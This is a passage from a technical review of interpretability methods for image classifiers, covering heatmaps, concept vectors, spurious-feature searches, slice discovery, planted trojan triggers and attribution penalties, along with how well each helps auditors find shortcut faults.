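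The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 50 and −49. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this but loses some relevance. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs receive 25 and −24.5, which sum to only 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, reports that using different rules for different layers gives maps that match the model's behaviour better than any single rule. It also warns that, under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance, so a bright spot is a reason to edit that part of the image and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

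### The wolf in the snow

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes a heatmap without access to the network's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for an image $x$:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random choice of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$.
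3. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from the list $z'$ of visible patches. It may use only a few patches, and copies closer to the original count more:

$$\min_g \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

4. Show the user the patches with the largest positive weights.

In the formula, $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The choice of patches limits what LIME can show. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no single patch explains its answer.

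The same paper describes the well-known wolf classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues made faulty on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

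The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

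| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 | 25 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Nearly half of the students had already mentioned snow as a possibility after seeing two mistakes chosen to expose it. The study shows that a heatmap can help people settle on the right suspicion when a classifier relies entirely on the wrong feature and they have seen mistakes that reveal it. It did not test whether heatmaps help people find an unknown fault among thousands of pictures.

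### The copyright tag

The fault in the horse classifier arose unintentionally. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The faulty model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns statistically and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

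In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the other model's was concentrated in the lower left corner of certain images, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

The researchers checked the heatmaps by editing the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified that picture as a horse. Erasing the tag left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because they show that the tag changes the Fisher vector classifier's output.

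The same model recognised boats mostly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The researchers measured this reliance on context by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The neural network had a much lower ratio on most classes. They suggest that it had learned more robust features from ImageNet, which has zebras and sorrel horses among its classes. The network's highest ratios were for furniture such as chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together.

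### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, and a few clean heatmaps do not establish that a model never uses a shortcut, as Delzer and Bender point out. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups so that a person has to look at only a few of each:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
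2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links (the graph Laplacian).
4. Look for a jump in the eigenvalues, which indicates the number of groups.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

The fourth step works because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If the heatmaps form four groups with only a few links between them, four eigenvalues are near zero and the fifth is clearly larger.

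SpRAy found four groups of horse images for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event. In the remaining two, it was on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers already knew about the tag from single heatmaps, so this mainly confirmed that the method works.

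SpRAy's more important finding was a fault in the neural network that had looked sound, caused by the researchers' own preprocessing. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding is usually plain blue sky, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated relevance in this padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

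Delzer and Bender reproduced the method on handwritten digits. They coloured half the zeros red and left the rest of the digits white, and SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the output of the clustering step as a two-dimensional map that a person can search for unusual clusters. The method probably works best for cues in a fixed position, such as tags and borders, because shrunken heatmaps are similar only if their bright areas overlap. Cues that can appear anywhere in the picture, such as a bird feeder, would be harder to isolate.

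### Concept activation vectors

A heatmap shows which pixels are important, but not what about them matters. If it highlights a patch of lake, the network could be responding to the ripples, the blue color or a bird's reflection. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts pixel maps with the questions people usually want to ask, such as whether a concept mattered and which of two concepts mattered more. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) to answer these questions. The user defines a concept with example pictures, and can do so after the network has been trained.

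To test for water, the user collects pictures with water and random pictures without it, and records the representation $f_l(x)$ of each picture $x$ at some layer $l$. The user then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of representations. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the CAV $v$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points to the side with water.

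The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is the gradient of the class score with respect to the representation, multiplied by this direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from the representation. If the gradient is $(0.5, 2)$ and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9. Moving the representation 0.1 units towards "water" would raise the waterbird score by about 0.19. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out. It ignores how large the sensitivities are. At the layer just before the output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 100%.

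A direction can also arise by chance. When the representation has thousands of entries and there are only a few dozen pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets, even two random ones. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) therefore describes a statistical test that compares the average sensitivity for the concept's pictures with the average for random pictures.

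Like a pixel gradient, a CAV's sensitivity measures how adding the concept would change the classifier's output, not how much the concept contributed to a particular answer. The larger limitation is that the user has to think of the concept first. A CAV could have been used to test for copyright tags, but nobody suspected that the classifier relied on them.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Large searches avoid this limitation by starting from the network's own neurons. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's average activation by its weight in the last layer and selected the five neurons with the largest products. Five crowd workers judged each neuron after seeing the five images that activated it most, heatmaps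 of its activity, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. If most of the workers said the pattern was on a separate object or in the background, it counted as spurious.

The search covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found 160 spurious features in 93 of them. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The researchers had selected classes with especially high or low accuracy, so the proportion may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

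They then tested ordinary networks by adding noise to the region of one feature at a time. Without noise, a ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over all classes, however, noise lowered accuracy about as much in spurious regions as in core ones. This doesn't show that networks rely equally on both kinds of feature, because the two tests used different sets of images.

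*Spuriosity Rankings* extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. It replaces noise with a comparison of unaltered photographs. The spuriosity of an image is the average activation of its class's spurious neurons, after rescaling each neuron to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the class:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in \mathcal S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

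Here $\mathcal S(c)$ is the set of spurious neurons for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. Images of otters in rippling water rank high, and images of otters on land rank low. The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. Averaged over the 357 classes, accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the low-ranked images for all 89 models.

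The models also did badly on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method. Some of the low-ranked photographs may be harder to classify, which would also affect every model, but the researchers' repair experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Retraining the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images per class reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on images that the model had misclassified did not close the gap and lowered accuracy more.

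In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for pictures that prominently showed a car's body. Car bodies are a core feature of other ImageNet classes, so predicting one of those instead is often reasonable. Many such pictures contain several objects, which makes the single official label questionable.

The same method can search a smaller dataset if the user fits a new last layer on top of the adversarially trained network. In CelebA's hair-colour task, where researchers had focused on gender, it found neurons that responded to faces. The images that activated these neurons most strongly were mainly of people of one race, and those that activated them least were mainly of people of another. The researchers infer that a model would probably fail on blond people with brown skin, but their evidence is example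 images, not a measured drop in accuracy. Singla and Feizi had cautioned that heatmaps may not reveal attributes such as race and gender, which have no location in the picture.

### Features that are enough on their own

Spurious features don't always do much harm. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looks for harmful ones, which make a network predict a class even when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder alone is enough to make a network predict "hummingbird".

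They searched combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of weighted activations, the terms that add up to the class score, that vary most among the class's training images. The score is then a constant plus the contributions $\alpha_l$ of the components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

Ranking features by how much their contribution varies across images helps find those that appear in only some of the images. About 15% of the hummingbird images clearly show a feeder. A feature that adds 10 points in 15% of images and nothing in the rest contributes 1.5 points on average, so it ranks below a feature that always adds 2 points when ranked by average, but above it when ranked by variation. None of the five neurons ranked highest by the earlier method corresponded to the feeder.

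For each component, the program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution. For each class, it kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. A machine-learning researcher then looked through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and kept 322, which came from 233 classes.

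| Search | Candidates judged | Spurious | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 | 160 | 93 of 232 (40%) |
| *Spuriosity Rankings* | 5,000 | 630 | 357 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | about 10,000 | 322 | 233 of 1,000 (23%) |

The figure in the last row is lower because that search used a stricter definition and a different method. All three searches used adversarially trained networks, which rely more on backgrounds than ordinary networks do, so the features they found may not matter to ordinary networks. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the object, and called the dataset Spurious ImageNet.

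The AUC here is the probability that a network gives a higher class score to a real example of the class than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| Network and training data (2022) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
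| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.912 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, probably helps because it has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. The test photographs exaggerate the weakness of some networks, because each was included only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it. Those four included the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a smaller ConvNeXt. But ordinary networks misclassified the photographs often enough to show that the features are not specific to adversarially trained networks.

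The researchers also tried SpuFix, a repair that requires no retraining and subtracts the spurious components' positive contributions from the class score. It raised the adversarially trained network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-L, the AUC rose only from 0.803 to 0.819.

People still had to judge every candidate in these searches. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) aims to remove that step. It uses a multimodal model such as CLIP to turn each neuron into a vector that represents the meaning of the images that activate it. An auditor can then search the neurons, or compare those of two networks, without viewing them one at a time. The search depends on how well the multimodal model represents images from the field, which matters most for specialised images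 such as pathology slides. A text search also has the same difficulty as CAVs, because the auditor has to know what to look for. Someone also has to decide whether a neuron for water is a fault, since water is a spurious feature for an otter but part of the definition of a lakeshore.

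## Do these tools reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

Heatmaps can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Researchers found the copyright tag in the horse pictures and the sky padding in the aeroplane pictures without looking for either. But these cases don't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many other faults the same heatmaps missed.

Confirming a suspected fault is easier than finding an unsuspected one. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags can collect X-rays with tags, check whether the heatmaps highlight the tags, and erase them to see whether the network's answers change. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to notice the tags first. To measure how well a tool supports either task, researchers usually plant a fault in a network and check whether the tool reveals it.

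### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They did this by adding a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

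To check that a network had really learned the cue, they computed a spurious score. For a cue that marks class $j$, it is

$$P\big(f(x_{\text{with cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue. If a network puts 100 untagged X-rays in other age groups and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. Normal networks had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

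The researchers then compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There were three main measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the faulty network's heatmap for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High values are good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and the normal network's heatmaps for images without the cue. High values are bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
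- False alarm compares the two networks' heatmaps for images with the cue. High values are bad, because the normal network then seems to use the cue too.

Each cell in the table gives the range for three methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients), followed by the value for guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

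| Cue and images | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 |
| Tag, knee | 0.47–0.51; 0.76 | 0.32–0.35; 0.66 | 0.45–0.47; 0.69 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.79; 0.88 | 0.39–0.42; 0.64 | 0.59–0.68; 0.73 |
| Blur, hand | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |
| Blur, knee | 0.13–0.18; 0.31 | 0.22–0.27; 0.67 | 0.33–0.38; 0.58 |
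| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.31; 0.35 | 0.33–0.38; 0.71 | 0.47–0.56; 0.73 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but did not mark the blur well. They also marked the tag when the network did not use it. For dog pictures with a tag, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal networks and 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty ones. A bright tag in one of these heatmaps is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses it.

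Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps give no sign of the tag when the auditor's images don't contain it. That fits guided backpropagation, but the other three methods have values of 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The faulty networks' heatmaps looked different from the normal ones, but the difference might not warn an auditor. Two normal networks with different random seeds might differ as much, and an auditor usually has only one network to look at.

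This measure also assumes the worst case, in which the auditor never sees the cue. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag, so an auditor who looked at ten random horse heatmaps would have had an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). For a cue in 1% of the pictures, the chance is about 10%, even with perfect heatmaps.

Concept activation vectors had the same limitation. The researchers tested the hand networks for sensitivity to parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. The method detected the fault when the researchers tested specifically for the tag or the stripes, but it failed on the blur even when they tested for it. They also tried cutting images into segments to find concepts automatically. This isolated the tag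 in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The third kind of tool was influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the network's loss on a test image. When the test image had a tag, more of the most influential training images had tags for a faulty network than for a sound one. But to discover the fault this way, an auditor would have to choose a test image with a tag and then notice what the training images had in common.

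### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and gave the other group no warning. The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in mean rating from people who saw only the predictions, so it can appear even where the medians are equal.

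| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, normal model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

The researchers judged a tool effective if people who used it rejected the faulty model. They conclude that no tool was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only concept activation was effective for those who had, when the cue was visible. Those participants gave a median score of 2, two points lower than the group without explanations.

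Among people who were given no warning, all three tools lowered the median rating of the faulty model by one point, to the middle of the scale. With heatmaps or concept activation, people also rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, a difference that did not appear without explanations. Influential training images made people equally doubtful of both models. The paper gives medians rather than standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is relative to the spread of opinion. The effect is also of limited use to developers, because a developer who doubts a model still doesn't know what to fix.

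### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to both the three measures and the pessimistic conclusion. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps of known quality. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection and 0.996 for cause for concern, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and 0.991, so the measures barely distinguished a perfect tool from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random images have an SSIM far below 0.1. The values must therefore depend heavily on how the maps are made, which makes a fixed scale of "weak" and "high" similarity unreliable.

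Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier:

1. For each cue, train 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

The accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

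$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

The experiments tested three cues (a small square in the corner, a stripe and random noise) on two datasets of computer-drawn shapes. The table gives the range of results across the cues.

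| Explanation (2022) | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 71.7–83.1% | 98.7–100% |
| Influential training images | 79.5–88.7% | 67.5–86.7% |
| Extracted concepts | 70.7–74.4% | 56.9–72.0% |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier was at least 98.4% accurate even when given heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class the cue never marked. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

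This answers the objection only in part. It shows that a fault leaves traces in the explanations, even for images unrelated to the fault. But the second classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 networks, each labelled by whether it relied on the cue. An auditor who has a single network and suspects no particular fault has no such examples. A closer test would train the second classifier on explanations from networks that rely on squares or stripes, then check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise. The results don't conflict with the study of 200 people, because this study did not test whether people could find the fault.

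### Grouping a model's mistakes

Another approach is to look for what the model's errors have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many such networks rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and so they miss untreated patients. If the images have no labels for drains, an auditor sees only a list of missed cases. Slice discovery methods sort such a list into groups, or slices, that a person can describe.

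Domino represents each image as a CLIP vector $z_i$. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups $S_j$, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. With $\gamma = 0$, the groups would simply contain similar-looking images. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups in which the model also makes the same kind of mistake.

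To describe a group in words, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of its images and subtracts the average vector of the most common class in the group. If the group consists of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, this removes what landbirds generally look like and ideally leaves something close to "water". Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose CLIP vector best matches the remainder.

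The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with at least one failing group they had defined in advance. Domino found 36% of these groups, and earlier methods found at most 23%. In the photographs, for groups caused by a spurious correlation, Domino ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases and in the top ten in 55.4%.

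For spurious correlations, however, a much simpler method grouped the images better. It sorts them only by their correct label and the model's answer, so all the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds form one group. This probably works because most mistakes by a model that relies on a shortcut are on minority images, as in the calculation for Just Train Twice. The more elaborate grouping helped most when the failing group was merely rare or had wrong labels.

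Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, make the mistakes more informative by first making the model worse. They train a network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes it to rely on the simplest cue. To choose the penalty $\lambda$ without group labels, they look for the largest average variance, within each class, of the probability the network gives the correct label:

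$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[p_\lambda(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $D_c$ contains the images of class $c$. A network that gives every image a probability of 1 has a variance of zero. A network that gives a probability of 1 to the 95% of images with the usual background and 0 to the other 5% has a variance of 0.0475. The method then groups the images of each class with a mixture model similar to Domino's.

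The researchers tested FACTS on Waterbirds, CelebA and versions of NICO++, a set of everyday photographs in which they created 30 failing groups. They measured the share of the first ten images in a discovered group that belonged to the failing group, and report improvements of up to 35 percentage points over earlier methods. The groups come from a deliberately biased network, so they show which correlations in the data a network could exploit. An auditor still has to check whether the network in use exploits them.

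Methods like these can't find a group that is missing from the images they sort. If every photograph of a landbird shows it on land, the methods have no misclassified photographs of landbirds over water to group.

### Do people draw the right conclusion from a group?

Most tests of slice discovery use failing groups that researchers had already labelled. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used faults that nobody had planted. They trained an ordinary network to detect objects in photographs, then ran two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the images of five kinds of object, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a control, they made groups of randomly chosen mistakes.

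Fifteen computer science students with some machine-learning experience each saw 12 groups of 20 images. For each group, they described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for more images matching each description, found enough for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on that kind of object in general.

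| Groups shown (2023) | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 6.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. This large difference is some of the best evidence that an automated tool helps people find natural failures. But more than a quarter of the descriptions with Domino were still wrong, as were about half of those with PlaneSpot.

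The wrong descriptions were hard to spot. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, because the methods look for images the model got wrong, they may pick out the few failures from a group on which the model usually does well. For example, all the images might show broccoli on pizza, even though the model recognises most broccoli on pizza. People also saw different things in the same images. The three people who saw each group of images all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%.

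A description of a failure can also be correct without naming a spurious feature. A model might miss broccoli on pizza because cheese covers the broccoli, rather than because the model relies on a plate to recognize it. The study measured whether people could say where a model fails. Finding out why would take a further test, such as editing the background.

### Planted faults in ImageNet networks

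Feature synthesis tools can reveal a fault without needing images that trigger it. They use the network to construct a picture that makes it predict a chosen class. If a network predicts "cicada" whenever it sees a fork, the pictures constructed for "cicada" should look a bit like forks.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools could reveal 12 faults, or trojans, planted in an ImageNet network. Each trojan makes the network predict an unrelated class when the image contains a particular trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network predict "bullfrog". Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. The patches worked in 92% to 98% of cases and the styles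 in 82% to 100%, but the ordinary objects in only 31% to 43%.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an unusually easy task. They ran each method on images containing a patch and measured how closely the heatmap matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat a program that just draws the edges in a picture.

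They then showed pictures from nine synthesis tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time, but none of the tools worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine was slightly but not significantly better than using any single tool.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which entrants tried to beat that record. One team did, by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. A harder task was to identify the secret triggers for four more faults in the network, all of them ordinary objects. Entrants knew which class each trigger led to, but had no list of options to choose from.

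| Method (2024) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Prototype Generation | found | found | found | missed |
| FEUD | found | missed | found | found |
| TextCAVs | found | found | found | found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | found | found | found | found |

Together, the five entries found 15 of the 20. The guesses came from people who knew their methods well, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary developer would do.

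TextCAVs makes concept activation vectors from words instead of example pictures. It learns a linear map from CLIP's vectors to the network's representation, so any word can be converted into a direction there and tested. A language model supplied a long list of words related to the ImageNet classes. For each class, the program then listed the five words for which the faulty network's sensitivity most exceeded that of an ordinary ImageNet network.

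That comparison makes the method less useful for natural faults. The planted faults stood out because the ordinary network did not have them. But if both networks have learned from the same photographs that a bird feeder means "hummingbird", their sensitivities to the word "feeder" will be similar and the fault will not appear on the list. A user can also explore the words without a reference network, but then has to judge which ones are suspicious.

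### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper, because networks tend to learn trojans as very strong associations. They planted each ordinary-object fault by relabelling about one training image in 1,500. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, so relabelling images with forks as "cicada" would add about 800 images to the roughly 1,200 of real cicadas. Forks would then appear in about 40% of the images labelled "cicada", whereas bird feeders clearly appear in about 15% of the hummingbird images. Adebayo and colleagues' networks were also extreme cases, since adding the cue had to change the answer more than 85% of the time.

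The tests also give participants information a developer wouldn't normally have. Participants in the trojan tests knew there was a fault and saw pictures for the class it affected. A developer who audits an ImageNet network has a thousand classes to check and may find nothing wrong with most of them.

In one respect, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Nobody would guess that a fork leads to "cicada", but many people would suspect that a waterbird classifier relies on water before they saw any explanation, just as many students in the wolf study suspected snow. Natural faults are easier in this respect only when people can guess them, and people may not need a tool to find those.

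The most consistent finding is that these tools miss faults that aren't confined to one part of the image. Heatmaps and concept activation missed the background blur even when the researchers knew what to look for, and none of the nine synthesis tools helped people identify a style. The purple stain in pathology slides is a naturally occurring fault of this kind, so these tools may be weakest in pathology, one of the fields where an unnoticed shortcut does the most harm.

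## Does training a classifier to look at the right regions make it robust?

Once researchers know that a network relies on the background, they can use its heatmap in training, usually by adding a penalty to the loss when attribution falls outside the object. Other methods hide the background from the network instead. Both approaches can raise worst-group accuracy, but the evidence for hiding the background is stronger, because a network's heatmap can improve without the network becoming more robust.

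### A penalty on the gradient

The best-known attribution penalty comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, restate it in a form that works with any differentiable attribution map:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - M_i)\,\hat A_i^2$$

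The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is a penalty summed over the pixels $i$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The mask $M_i$ is 1 where a person has marked the pixel as relevant and 0 elsewhere, so $1 - M_i$ drops the relevant pixels from the sum. $\hat A_i$ is the pixel's attribution divided by the largest absolute value in the map, and squaring it makes positive and negative values count equally. Ross and colleagues used the gradient as the attribution.

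A linear model shows how this can help. Take the earlier memorisation example with no minority images, in which training finds the smallest weights $c$ (core feature, size 1) and $s$ that give every image a score of 1. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is simply its weight. Penalising the background's gradient (without the rescaling, to keep the sums simple) therefore means minimising

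$$c^2 + (1+\lambda)s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + 3s = 1$$

The solution is $c = (1+\lambda)/(10+\lambda)$ and $s = 3/(10+\lambda)$, and a new minority image scores

$$c - 3s = \frac{\lambda - 8}{\lambda + 10}$$

With no penalty the score is −0.8, as before. It stays negative until $\lambda$ reaches 8, and at $\lambda = 90$ it is 0.82. The penalty corrects the model without any minority images because the mask identifies which of two equally predictive features is the intended one. Group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot correct the model without minority images.

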